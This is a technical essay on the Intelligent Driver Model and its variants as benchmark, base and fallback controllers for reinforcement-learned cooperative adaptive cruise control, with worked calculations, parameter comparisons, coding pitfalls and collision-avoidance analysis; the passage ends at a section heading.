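# The Intelligent Driver Model as a Base and Fallback Controller for Learned Cooperative Cruise Control

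## Cruise control, cooperative cruise control and the uses of a simple driving rule

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that matches a car's speed to the vehicle in front. The driver chooses a top speed and a following distance, and the car holds that speed on an open road. Behind a slower vehicle, a radar, camera or lidar measures the distance and how fast it is changing, and the car controls the throttle and brakes to keep the chosen distance while the driver steers. According to MITRE's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), 10 of 14 driver-assistance features, including ACC, had reached more than half of new US vehicles by model year 2023. Older cars leave the road slowly, though, and the National Safety Council cites an estimate that only 24% of registered US vehicles will have ACC with lane centring by 2029.

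An ACC controller works only from its own sensors, which in practice detect only the vehicle directly ahead. In a line of such cars, the third cannot detect the first car's braking until the second slows down. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014) puts the total delay of a quick ACC car, from sensing to braking, at 1.5 s, so the fourth car in line responds to the first car's braking 4.5 s late. The braking also gets harder as it passes back. In tests by California PATH, the Berkeley research programme behind that work, a deceleration of 0.1 g by the first car (about 1 m/s²) could easily become 0.3 g by the fourth. These lines therefore lacked string stability, the property that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back through a line of vehicles.

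Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. Each vehicle broadcasts its speed, position, acceleration and its controller's latest commands by radio many times a second. A follower can receive a braking command within one update interval, 100 ms, and start to brake before the vehicle ahead has measurably slowed. It can also receive data from vehicles that its radar cannot reach. Quicker reactions allow closer following. Shladover and colleagues give an average of about 1.4 s behind the car ahead for human drivers and about 0.6 s for CACC. A 5 m car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) takes 0.2 s to pass a given point, so human drivers would pass at one car every 1.6 s, or 2,250 an hour, and CACC cars at one every 0.8 s, or 4,500 an hour. In PATH's traffic simulations, the CACC flow was somewhat lower, reaching almost 4,000 cars an hour only when every car was equipped,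 compared with a standard 2,000.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) led a demonstration on Interstate 66 in Virginia, described in its *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024), in which three heavy trucks drove in line at up to 55 mph (89 km/h) with 0.6 s gaps between them. At 55 mph, 0.6 s is about 15 m, less than the length of a tractor and trailer. The second trailer blocks the third driver's view of the first truck, but FHWA explains that in such a string the radio keeps the lead truck "visible" to the third truck's controller at all times. As planned, a car then pulled in between the trucks. The truck behind it slowed until the set time gap was restored, and when the car left the lane, the truck accelerated and closed the gap to the truck ahead.

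An ordinary car that cuts in sends no data, so the vehicle behind it returns to plain ACC for as long as the car stays. Jeroen Ploeg's CACC controller, which Shladover and colleagues describe, has a supervisory layer that can make this switch automatically.

Most work on learned control calls any line of vehicles following one another automatically a platoon, including lines like the one on Interstate 66. Shladover and colleagues would not call that line a platoon, because they reserve the word for vehicles that hold a fixed distance in metres at any speed. They call a line on a fixed time gap a "CACC string".

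The radio technology used for CACC is changing. The FCC, the US communications regulator, set aside spectrum near 5.9 GHz for traffic uses in 1999, and CACC research in the 2010s relied on DSRC, a Wi-Fi-like system in that band. The FCC has since chosen a cellular technology, C-V2X, to replace it. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adopts Rules Facilitating the Transition to C-V2X Technology* (2024) reports that the 2024 order gives DSRC two years from publication in the Federal Register. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850–5.925 GHz Band; Correction* gives the publication date as 13 December 2024, so DSRC operation in the band ends in mid-December 2026. A controller tuned to DSRC's delays and dropouts needs to be checked again on C-V2X.

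### Gaps, times and jerk

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s with its front bumper 30 m behind the rear bumper of the car ahead. The gap is 30 m, and the time gap, which is the gap divided by the follower's own speed, is 1.2 s. Many papers call the time gap "headway". Strictly, headway is measured from front bumper to front bumper, so it includes the leader's length, which adds 0.2 s here. When the time gap is 0.6 s, confusing the two gives an error of a third. The formula often shows which quantity a paper uses. Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024), in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, report "headway" but subtract the leader's length, so theirs is a time gap.

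The closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's, here 5 m/s, and it is positive when the gap is shrinking. Papers differ on the sign. Jiang and colleagues feed their controller the leader's speed minus the follower's, but the underlying driving formula requires the opposite sign. Mixing up the two makes the car brake less the faster it closes on the leader.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two cars collide if neither changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 30 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives a TTC of 6 s. Safety studies commonly count how often TTC drops below 4 s and below 1.5 s, which at that closing speed happens at gaps of 20 m and 7.5 m. The trucks on Interstate 66 all travel at the same speed, so their closing speed is zero and they have no TTC, yet a 15 m gap leaves a human driver no time to react if the truck in front brakes hard.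 A good TTC record therefore means little unless the time gaps are reported with it.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² over one second has a jerk of 2 m/s³. A controller that issues a new command every 0.1 s and makes the same change in a single step produces a jerk of 20 m/s³.

### Learning to follow by trial and error

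In reinforcement learning (RL), an engineer writes a scoring formula instead of a driving rule, and a training program searches for the rule that scores highest. Jiang and colleagues use a fairly typical set-up for cruise control. Every 0.1 s the controller receives an observation consisting of the car's speed and acceleration, the gap and the speed difference. It returns an action, which is an acceleration in most such studies and a correction to an acceleration in theirs. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called weights. After each step the controller receives a reward, which in their study is a weighted sum of three terms. The first peaks near a preferred time gap. The second is zero while TTC stays above 4 s and drops ever more steeply below that. The third is a penalty proportional to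 the square of the jerk. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over a whole drive, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

The drives are simulated. Jiang and colleagues took 1,400 recordings of one car following another on Interstate 80 in California and kept 30% of them for testing. Each training run replays one recording as the lead car, so that car's braking is real, and places simulated cars behind it. At every step the simulator updates each car's speed from its acceleration and its position from its speed. The simulated cars reach a commanded acceleration at once, whereas real engines and brakes take time to respond.

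An untrained network starts from random weights, so its first accelerations are unrelated to the gap. Thirty metres behind a slower car, it is about as likely to speed up as to brake. When it crashes, training has to work out which of the sixty decisions in the last six seconds were at fault, from penalties that mostly arrive near the end. Runs commonly stop at the crash, so the early data also contain many moments just before a crash and very little steady following, which the car will do nearly all the time. Training can find better actions only by trying ones the current policy would not choose, and some of those are worse.

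When Jiang and colleagues had the network set the acceleration directly, training was often unstable, and they needed arbitrary safety limits to prevent collisions. They argue that the policy does not learn how to drive in situations where a limit overrides it. Researchers have nevertheless continued to apply RL to platoons. *Unveiling Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Cooperative Learning Based Planning Strategy* (2025) lists controllers that combine RL with genetic algorithms and with dynamic programming, and *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) applies deep RL to platoons that mix automated and human-driven vehicles.

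### What a hand-written rule is good for

A driving rule written by an engineer brakes for a slower car from the first step of the first run, and anyone can read the rule to see why. People who train policies use such rules in several places.

The most common use of a simple driving rule is as a benchmark. A learned policy should outperform some baseline, and a published formula takes little compute to run. But if nobody fitted the formula's parameters to the same roads and goals, part of the learned policy's advantage comes from the benchmark's bad settings.

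The rule can also act as a base controller, computing an acceleration to which the learned policy adds a correction. If the corrections are small, the car mostly follows the one ahead sensibly, even when they are random. Jiang and colleagues chose this approach to address their unstable training.

A policy in training also needs other cars around it, and a simple formula can drive hundreds of them at once. However, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* that a model which avoids collisions by design is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. A policy that brakes late and hard may avoid collisions in simulation only because the simulated car behind it always reacts in time.

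Finally, the rule can act as a safeguard for the learned policy. It can be part of a safety filter, which changes a proposed action only as much as a safety condition requires, or it can be a fallback controller, which takes over completely. Zhou and colleagues describe a scheme by Cao and colleagues in which an automated vehicle uses its learned policy only if that policy outperforms the rule. Zhou and colleagues also find that platoon studies regularly use the rule to represent a connected vehicle in degraded operation.

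Simulated traffic should reproduce the faults of human drivers, which a fallback controller should avoid. A fallback also has a harder task than a controller that has been driving all along, because it must start from whatever situation the learned policy has created. A rule that never comes within 8 m of a slower car when it drives the whole time may have no good response available if it takes over at 8 m.

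### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula in all of these roles is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) proposed it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to explain traffic jams on German freeways, rather than to control cars. They studied about 100 traffic breakdowns and simulated representative ones on stretches of up to 13 km, using only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends. By varying one parameter, the time gap that drivers aim for, they reproduced the different kinds of jam in between, at least qualitatively.

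An earlier formula from the 1960s avoided collisions but implied accelerations of around 30 m/s², several times what a car can do. The optimal-velocity model of 1995 ignored speed differences between cars. With typical settings, it avoided crashes only if drivers adjusted their speed within 0.9 s, whereas realistic adjustment times are 10 s or more. Treiber and colleagues made braking in the IDM depend on closing speed, and they listed as one of the model's advantages that it "behaves accident-free" as a result.

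The IDM is now used far beyond its original purpose. By May 2025, Zhou and colleagues counted 3,458 citations in the Web of Science, or 138 a year, the most of any classic car-following model on both measures. The optimal-velocity model came second, with 2,628 citations, or 88 a year. The IDM is also built into SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. But citations measure its popularity among traffic researchers, who, Zhou and colleagues note, often choose its parameters to produce stop-and-go waves. Control engineers don't want these waves, and a cruise controller that used parameters from one of those studies would produce them.

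Anyone who builds on the IDM, or has to judge a system that does, needs to know from which starting states, and with what brakes and delays, it avoids a collision. They also need to know which parameters make it damp a speed wave and which make it amplify one. Finally, they need to know how much of its collision avoidance and wave damping remains once a learned policy adjusts the acceleration that the formula computes.

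## The IDM formula and the choice of its parameters

With v for a car's own speed, s for its gap and Δv for its closing speed, the IDM formula is:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s∗/s)²]

The symbol s∗ stands for the desired gap, which has a formula of its own:

s∗ = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

Here max(0, …) means the larger of zero and the expression after the comma. The six remaining symbols, a, b, v₀, δ, s₀ and T, are parameters that the controller's designer fixes in advance.

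The 1 in the bracket means that a car pulling away from standstill on an empty road accelerates at a, the maximum acceleration. The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration as the car gains speed and brings it to zero at the desired speed v₀. A larger exponent δ delays this reduction. With the usual value of 4, the car accelerates at 94% of a at half its desired speed and at 34% of a at nine tenths of it.

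The term (s∗/s)² makes the car brake for the car ahead. It reduces the acceleration by a/9 when the gap is three times the desired gap, by a when the two are equal, and by 4a when the gap is half the desired gap. Zhou and colleagues justify the square with Stevens' power law, which describes how perceived intensity grows with the physical stimulus. A better reason for a controller is that an exponent of 1 or less would lead to collisions when a car closes fast on an obstacle, as Treiber and colleagues show in the 2000 paper.

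The desired gap has three parts. The minimum gap s₀ is the bumper-to-bumper distance in a standing queue. The distance vT is what the car covers in T seconds, so T is roughly the time gap in steady following. The last part, vΔv/(2√(ab)), lengthens the desired gap when the car is closing on its leader. It includes the maximum acceleration a so that a cancels when this part dominates. The braking is then (vΔv)²/(4bs²), so b is the only parameter that determines how hard the car brakes for a much slower vehicle. The parameter b is usually called the comfortable deceleration, but it is not a limit, and an IDM car that is too close to its leader brakes far harder than b.

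### One acceleration by hand

In this example, a car travels at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s. The parameters are those of the 2000 paper: a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s², T = 1.6 s, s₀ = 2 m, v₀ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and δ = 4.

- The closing speed is 25 − 20 = 5 m/s, and 2√(0.73 × 1.67) is 2.21 m/s².
- The closing part of the desired gap is 25 × 5 / 2.21 = 56.6 m.
- The desired gap is 2 + 40 + 56.6 = 98.6 m.
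- The braking term is (98.6/30)² = 10.80.
- The speed term is (25/33.3)⁴ = 0.32.
- The acceleration is 0.73 × (1 − 0.32 − 10.80) = −7.4 m/s².

That is an emergency stop. If the leader holds 20 m/s, braking steadily at 0.42 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision, so the IDM car brakes nearly 18 times as hard as it needs to. The 30 m gap is too short even for equal speeds, which require 42 m, and the closing speed more than doubles the desired gap. In the textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, Treiber and Kesting attribute such overreactions to the model's design goal of avoiding a collision even if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill.

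### The gap an IDM car settles at

Behind a leader at constant speed, an IDM car ends up at the same speed, with zero acceleration and zero closing speed. Setting both to zero in the formula leaves

1 − (v/v₀)^δ = ((s₀ + vT)/s)²

and solving for s gives the equilibrium gap:

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

The numerator is the gap a builder probably had in mind when choosing T. The denominator is below 1 at any speed above zero and shrinks towards zero as the car nears its desired speed. With the parameters of the 2000 paper:

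| Speed | s₀ + vT | Equilibrium gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 26.0 m | 26.6 m | 1.8 s |
| 25 m/s | 42.0 m | 50.8 m | 2.0 s |
| 30 m/s | 50.0 m | 85.3 m | 2.8 s |
| 33 m/s | 54.8 m | 276 m | 8.4 s |

The steady-state gap grows near the desired speed because the formula adds its two reductions together. At such speeds the free-road part supplies hardly any acceleration, while the braking term is above zero for any car ahead, however distant, so the two balance only at a very long gap. At 30 m/s, with 5 m cars, lengthening the gap from 50 m to 85 m lowers the flow from about 1,960 to 1,200 cars an hour in a lane.

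This matters for cooperative cruise control, which is meant to keep gaps short. Setting T = 0.6 s to get the 0.6 s time gap of a CACC string gives a gap of 20.6 m at 25 m/s, which is 0.82 s. Getting 0.6 s at that speed takes T = 0.42 s, and the right value is different at every other speed. Raising v₀ also shortens the gap. With v₀ at 160 km/h, the 85 m gap at 30 m/s falls to 56 m, but then something other than the IDM has to keep the car within the speed limit.

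### Two parameter sets

Jiang and colleagues took the parameter values for the IDM beneath their learned policy from an earlier fit to the road recordings they train on. On paper, these values look close to the original ones.

| | Treiber and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.73 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration b | 1.67 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Time gap T | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
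| Minimum gap s₀ | 2 m | 2 m |
| Desired speed v₀ | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Exponent δ | 4 | 4 |
| *What follows from them:* | | |
| 0 to 100 km/h on an empty road | about 45 s | about 11 s |
| Equilibrium gap at 25 m/s | 50.8 m | 47.8 m |
| Extra desired gap per 1 m/s of closing speed, at 25 m/s | 11.3 m | 5.1 m |
| Acceleration at 25 m/s, 30 m gap, equal speeds | −0.9 m/s² | −3.2 m/s² |
| The same, closing at 5 m/s | −7.4 m/s² | −12.0 m/s² |

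The gaps hardly differ between the two sets, and nearly all of the difference in behaviour comes from the maximum acceleration a, which is four times as large in the later set. Treiber and colleagues chose 0.73 m/s² to represent everyday driving, and they give 10 to 20 s as the shortest time in which an average car can reach 100 km/h. The later set therefore describes a driver who uses full throttle whenever there is room.

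A large *a* also describes a driver who brakes hard. In the part of the braking that depends on the steady gap, *s*₀ + *vT*, *a* does not cancel, so a car with a large *a* reacts more strongly to a gap that is too short. This is why the acceleration is −3.2 instead of −0.9 m/s² when the speeds are equal. A strong reaction can be useful, because *a* and *T* largely determine whether a line of cars damps a speed wave. But a road car cannot brake at 12 m/s². Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, took 8 m/s² as the physical maximum in their simulations and capped the model's braking there. Any simulator that uses the raw formula in its equations of motion needs such a cap, or its cars will stop in shorter distances than real cars can.

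A builder who copies values from the online guide *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* would get a = 0.3 m/s² for both cars and trucks, a value chosen to encourage stop-and-go traffic. The guide gives 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as the realistic range. The value in the 2000 paper is slightly below that range, and the value in Jiang and colleagues is somewhat above it. For T, the guide gives a realistic range of 0.8 to 2 s, and sometimes less. Treiber and Kesting use T = 1.0 s for highway driving, with a = 1.0 and b = 1.5 m/s².

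### Faults in the code

The formula takes three lines of code, and there are two easy ways to get them wrong without anything crashing at first.

One mistake is to leave out the max. When the leader is pulling away, the closing-speed term in the desired gap is negative, and if it outweighs the other terms, the desired gap is negative too. The formula squares the desired gap, which removes the minus sign, so the car brakes hard even though the leader is pulling away. Suppose a car doing 35 m/s changes lane and ends up 15 m in front of a car doing 25 m/s. With the 2000 parameters and no max, the desired gap is −71 m and the following car's acceleration is −16 m/s². With the max, the desired gap is 2 m and the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

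The 2000 paper prints the formula without the max, and so do Jiang and colleagues. The omission has little effect in their study because they use a larger a. With their parameters, a car at 25 m/s has a negative desired gap only if its leader is more than 7.7 m/s faster, compared with 3.7 m/s for the 2000 parameters. Leaving out the max can therefore be harmless in one study and cause phantom emergency stops in another that uses a smaller a. Treiber and Kesting include the max in their chapter and give a second reason for it, which is that a queue starts moving too slowly without it.

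The other fault is to reverse the sign of Δv. The paper by Jiang and colleagues makes this easy to do, because it uses one symbol for both the policy's observation and the IDM's closing speed, which have opposite signs. For the car 30 m behind a slower leader, putting the observed value into the formula gives a desired gap of 14 m instead of 65 m, and an acceleration of +1.4 m/s² instead of −12.0 m/s². A test drive in steady following would look normal, because the closing speed is near zero.

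Treiber and Kesting list conditions that any sensible car-following rule should meet, and these make good automatic tests. Acceleration must fall as the car's own speed rises, must never fall as the gap grows, and must never rise as the closing speed grows. A sweep over a few thousand combinations of speed, gap and closing speed checks all three conditions quickly. The reversed sign fails the last condition, and so does the missing max if the sweep includes leaders much faster than the follower.

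If a stationary car is 1.5 m behind the next bumper and s₀ is 2 m, the IDM formula gives a negative acceleration, and a simulator that applies it directly moves the car backwards. The same happens when a braking car would reach zero speed partway through a time step. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* gives the usual remedy, which is to set any negative next speed to zero and move the car forward by v²/(2 × its deceleration), the distance it needs to stop from its current speed v.

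### Time steps and update schemes

The formula gives the acceleration at an instant, and a simulator has to use it to compute the car's movement over time steps of finite length h. The common schemes all change the speed by acceleration × h but differ in how they update the position. Euler's method moves the car by old speed × h. The ballistic update adds ½ × acceleration × h² to that distance, making it exact if the acceleration stays constant during the step.

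In *Comparing Numerical Integration Schemes for Time-Continuous Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kanagaraj (2014) simulated 20 IDM cars leaving a red light and stopping at another one 670 m on, with step lengths from 0.002 to 2.4 s. They measured the error in the tenth car's speed against a reference run with steps of 0.0001 s. For the same amount of computing, the ballistic update had about 30% of Euler's error. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) was the most accurate as long as everything changed smoothly, but when three cars cut in ahead of the test car, it was the least accurate, behind even Euler. RK4 evaluates the formula four times per step, and the extra evaluations are worthwhile only if the acceleration has no jumps. A cut-in makes the gap jump, which makes the acceleration jump too.

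Zhou and colleagues conclude from this study that the ballistic update is best for all practical purposes, and *Beyond corridor averages* (2026), a paper on validating freeway simulations, reports that it beat the other methods on accuracy and efficiency. Both go a little further than the study, in which Treiber and Kanagaraj recommended two schemes, the ballistic update and the trapezoidal rule. The trapezoidal rule averages the accelerations at the start and end of a step, and they called it the best in many practical situations. The ballistic update is still the sensible default for training a policy, because it needs one evaluation per step, copes with cut-ins and takes one more line of code than Euler. A builder who uses SUMO should check which scheme is switched on, because Zhou and colleagues list it among the simulators with the ballistic update, whereas Treiber and Kanagaraj wrote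 that it used plain Euler steps to move cars.

Jiang and colleagues use neither. Their simulator runs at 0.1 s and moves each car by its new speed × h, which overstates the effect of every change in speed. For a given series of accelerations, the error adds up to half a time step multiplied by the total change in speed. A car that brakes from 25 m/s to a stop therefore halts 1.25 m short of where it should, and using the old speed would put it 1.25 m too far on. The controller receives the gap at every step and corrects for some of this error. What remains matters little in ordinary following, but 1.25 m is more than half of the 2 m minimum gap, and the error makes crashes look rarer. At a step of 0.5 s, the error would be over 6 m.

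The step length also acts as a delay, because the car holds one acceleration until the next step. According to Treiber and Kanagaraj, an IDM with ballistic steps of length h behaves much like one with a reaction time of h/2. According to the guide, any step below 0.5 s gives essentially the same result, which holds for simulating traffic. But a step of 0.1 s corresponds to a delay of only 0.05 s, so a controller that works under those conditions has not yet been tested with the delays of real sensors and brakes.

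### IDM+ and the Improved IDM

Several variants repair the equilibrium gap, and the simplest is IDM+, which Treiber and Kanagaraj credit to Schakel, Knoop and van Arem. The original subtracts the speed term and the braking term from the same 1. IDM+ computes two separate accelerations and takes the smaller:

acceleration = min { a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ], a[1 − (s∗/s)²] }

Below the desired speed, the second expression is zero exactly when the gap equals s₀ + vT, so T is now the actual time gap after subtracting the minimum gap s₀. At 30 m/s, the equilibrium gap falls from 85 m to 50 m. The acceleration has a kink where the car switches from one expression to the other, but this made no noticeable difference to accuracy with the ballistic update.

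IDM+ does not fix another fault of the IDM. When a car enters a lower speed limit, v₀ drops below its current speed, and the speed term makes it brake even on an empty road. For a car travelling at 120 km/h that enters an 80 km/h limit, (v/v₀)⁴ is 5.06, and the car brakes at 3.0 m/s² with the 2000 parameters and at 12 m/s² with those of Jiang and colleagues.

Treiber and Kesting deal with both faults in what they call the Improved IDM. Its free-road acceleration is unchanged up to the desired speed, and above it becomes

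−b[1 − (v₀/v)^(aδ/b)]

which can never brake harder than b. In the example it gives 0.8 m/s² with the 2000 parameters and 1.8 m/s² with the later ones. The reaction to the car ahead depends on the ratio z = s∗/s:

| | Gap too short (z ≥ 1) | Gap long enough (z < 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At or below v₀ | a(1 − z²) | f(1 − z^(2a/f)) |
| Above v₀ | f + a(1 − z²) | f |

where f is the free-road acceleration. The model needs no new parameters, its equilibrium gap below the desired speed is exactly s₀ + vT, and the transition at z = 1 is smooth. Its cars keep the braking behaviour of the original when they approach a slower vehicle.

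Code for the Improved IDM needs one more guard, because at exactly the desired speed f is zero and the exponent 2a/f divides by zero. McCreesh, Gupta and Smith (2026) use the model to predict traffic in *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction*. They point out that the acceleration tends to zero at that speed, so the code can return zero. They also add a rule that a stopped car with a gap below s₀ stays where it is.

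For a cruise controller, there is little reason to prefer the original IDM to the Improved IDM. The original remains useful for simulating human traffic, because its rounded-off behaviour near the desired speed matches the curve that road detectors record. Switching to the Improved IDM requires retuning, because it follows more closely below the desired speed for the same T, and a policy trained to correct the original would be applying its corrections to a different controller.

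### The version for adaptive cruise control

IDM+ and the Improved IDM only slightly reduce braking when another car cuts in. With the 2000 parameters, both brake at 7.2 m/s² for the car 30 m behind a slower leader, compared with 7.4 m/s² for the original IDM.

Kesting and colleagues built their version for exactly this case. Human drivers often accept a short gap for a while because they assume that the car in front will not suddenly slam on its brakes. The paper turns that assumption into a formula, the constant-acceleration heuristic. It gives the highest acceleration that avoids a collision if the leader keeps its present acceleration for the next few seconds and the follower reacts without delay. Write u for the leader's speed and A for its acceleration, or for a if that is smaller. Then

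- if u·Δv ≤ −2sA, the heuristic gives v²A / (u² − 2sA);
- otherwise it gives A − Δv²/(2s), without the last term if the gap is opening.

The upper line applies if the leader is braking to a stop, so the follower has the gap plus the leader's stopping distance in which to stop. The lower line applies if the leader is still moving when the two vehicles are closest.

The heuristic cannot drive a car by itself. Behind a leader at the same constant speed it returns zero whatever the gap, so it would be content to sit one metre from a truck at 30 m/s. Kesting and colleagues use it only to judge whether the IDM is overreacting. If the IDM's acceleration is at or above the heuristic's, the car uses the IDM. Otherwise it uses

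(1 − c) · IDM + c · [CAH + b · tanh((IDM − CAH)/b)]

where IDM and CAH are the two accelerations. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, which means that the square bracket can never fall more than b below the heuristic. The mixing factor c, which the paper calls the coolness factor, is 0.99. At c = 0 the model is the plain IDM. At c = 1 a car at the same speed as its leader would stop caring how short a short gap is, and the remaining 1% of the IDM is there to prevent that.

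In the worked example the leader's acceleration is zero, and the heuristic gives −25/60 = −0.42 m/s². With the 2000 parameters, the mixture gives −2.1 m/s², compared with −7.4 for the IDM alone. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, it gives −2.5, compared with −12.0. If the leader is braking at 3 m/s², the heuristic gives −3.2 and the mixture with the 2000 parameters gives −4.9.

Kesting and colleagues simulated two cut-ins, each leaving a gap of 10 m. When both cars were travelling at 80 km/h, the IDM car braked at the 8 m/s² limit, while the new version stayed within the comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². Despite braking more gently, the new version slowed only to 69 km/h, compared with 68 km/h for the IDM car. When the car behind was travelling at 110 km/h, both versions began with near-maximum braking. The IDM car braked this hard for nearly the whole manoeuvre and never came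 closer than 5.5 m, while the new version eased off early and came within 4 m.

Those 1.5 m are the drawback. By construction, the new version never brakes harder than the IDM, so a proof that the IDM avoids a collision does not apply to it, and the paper's evidence that it remains essentially crash-free comes from simulation. It still looks like the better base controller, because a learned policy on top of it does not have to use its corrections to cancel emergency stops. The choice is harder for a fallback controller, because the two versions differ most at short gaps.

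This version also needs the leader's acceleration, which radar does not measure. In their chapter, Treiber and Kesting build the same mixture on the Improved IDM. They obtain the leader's acceleration by differencing speed measurements and warn about the errors this introduces. A CACC car receives the value by radio but needs a substitute whenever the messages stop.

### SEIDM

*SEIDM* (Safe and Efficient Intelligent Driver Model; Yao and Luo, 2026) is the most recent attempt to make the model less cautious. It keeps the original formula but multiplies the braking term by a risk factor raised to a power r. The risk factor is the larger of two ratios, 2.7 s divided by the time to collision and T divided by the actual time gap, with a short blend where the two are nearly equal. A factor below 1 weakens the braking term, which lets the car follow more closely, and a factor above 1 strengthens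 it.

They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA with 40 cars per lane, a desired speed of 100 km/h and a limit of 95 km/h. With r = 0.6, the cars settled 83.6 m apart instead of 102.7 m, in about 1,480 s instead of 2,470 s, and throughput rose from 925 to 1,136 cars an hour. Braking got harsher as r increased, with peak deceleration in their emergency test rising from 4.05 m/s² at r = 0 to 4.79 at r = 0.6 and 5.32 at r = 1.

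The improvement is real, but the baseline is weak. At 95% of the desired speed, the formula and the simulation both give an equilibrium gap of 102.7 m for the original IDM, whereas T = 1.6 s implies only 44 m. IDM+ and the Improved IDM hold 44 m by construction, but the comparison includes neither. It does include the classic Krauss car-following model, which settled at 44.3 m. Yao and Luo dismiss this gap as implausibly short, although it corresponds to a time gap of about 1.7 s. The evidence for safety is also weaker than the model's name suggests, since the paper's stability analysis shows only that speeds stay bounded and does not address gaps.

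SEIDM is less cautious only while the time gap is longer than T. In the milder of the two cut-ins above, with both cars at 80 km/h and 10 m apart, the time gap is 0.45 s and the risk factor is above 3. With r = 0.6, this factor roughly doubles a braking term that already far exceeded what the car can deliver.

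## Checking when the model avoids collisions

A car-following rule is collision-free if the gap never reaches zero, which depends on the starting state, the brakes, the delay and the time step. Many papers call the IDM collision-free without stating these conditions. The claim goes back to the 2000 paper, where Treiber and colleagues supported it with an argument about a car approaching a stationary obstacle.

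### The braking argument

Take a car at speed v with a standing obstacle at gap s. Constant braking of

b_k = v²/(2s)

would stop the car just as it touched the obstacle. This is the kinematic deceleration. At high speed the closing part dominates the IDM's desired gap, and the closing speed equals v, so the formula's braking reduces to v⁴/(4bs²), which is b_k²/b.

While b_k is below the comfortable deceleration b, the car brakes more gently than b_k, and Treiber and colleagues call the situation "under control". Above b it is an emergency, and the car brakes harder than b_k. They add that the braking tends to b in both cases, which they describe as easy to show and leave to the reader. The gap shrinks at rate v, so differentiating b_k gives

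db_k/dt = (v/s) · (dv/dt + b_k)

and putting in dv/dt = −b_k²/b gives

db_k/dt = (v·b_k/(s·b)) · (b − b_k)

The factor in front is positive while the car is moving, so b_k rises when it is below b and falls when it is above b.

Dividing by −v leaves an equation in the gap alone, which has an exact solution. With b = 2 m/s², a car that starts in an emergency and one that starts with plenty of room develop like this:

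| Share of the starting gap left | b_k, emergency | b_k, plenty of room |
|---|---|---|
| all | 4.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| half | 2.7 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| a quarter | 2.3 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| a tenth | 2.1 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Whether b_k returns to b depends on the exponent of the braking term, which is 2 in the IDM. With a general exponent n, the last factor in the equation becomes 1 − (b_k/b)^(n−1). For n = 1 this is zero, so b_k never changes, and a car that starts at 4 m/s² has to keep braking at 4 m/s² until it stops at the bumper ahead. For n below 1 the sign flips, so a car in an emergency brakes less than it needs to, b_k grows, and the car crashes. Any exponent above 1 would bring b_k back to b, but a larger one makes the car brake harder at first. In the emergency above, an exponent of 2 gives 8 m/s² at the start and an exponent of 3 gives 16 m/s².

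Under the simplified formula, the car has no safety margin because its speed reaches zero only when the gap does. The full formula includes the terms s₀ + vT, which the argument neglects. These terms make the car stop about s₀ short of the obstacle. They also make it brake harder early on than it would under the simplified formula, then ease off just before the stop.

The argument does not cover a moving leader, where the closing part of the braking is

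(v²/2s) · (Δv²/2s) / b

The first bracket is the braking the car would need if its leader stopped instantly, and the second is the braking it needs if the leader holds its speed. The formula multiplies the two, so the car brakes hard even when its leader is only a little slower.

### A standing car 50 m ahead

A car travels at 20 m/s and a standing car is 50 m ahead. The kinematic deceleration is 400/100 = 4 m/s². With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues (a = 3, b = 2, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, v₀ = 120 km/h), the IDM gives:

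- The closing part of the desired gap is 400/4.90 = 81.6 m, and the whole desired gap is 2 + 30 + 81.6 = 113.6 m.
- The braking term is (113.6/50)² = 5.17, and the speed term is 0.13.
- The acceleration is 3 × (1 − 0.13 − 5.17) = −12.9 m/s².

The simplified formula, b_k²/b, accounts for 8 m/s² of the 12.9 m/s² of braking that the model computes. The car in Jiang and colleagues' simulator does brake at 12.9 m/s², because their update applies the computed acceleration with no limit or delay. The computed braking drops quickly as the car slows, and the car stops about 2 m short.

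No road car can brake this hard. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, puts emergency braking on a dry road at about 9 m/s² and the limit in ISO 15622, the adaptive cruise control standard, at about 5 m/s².

### Cars that reverse, and speeds that diverge

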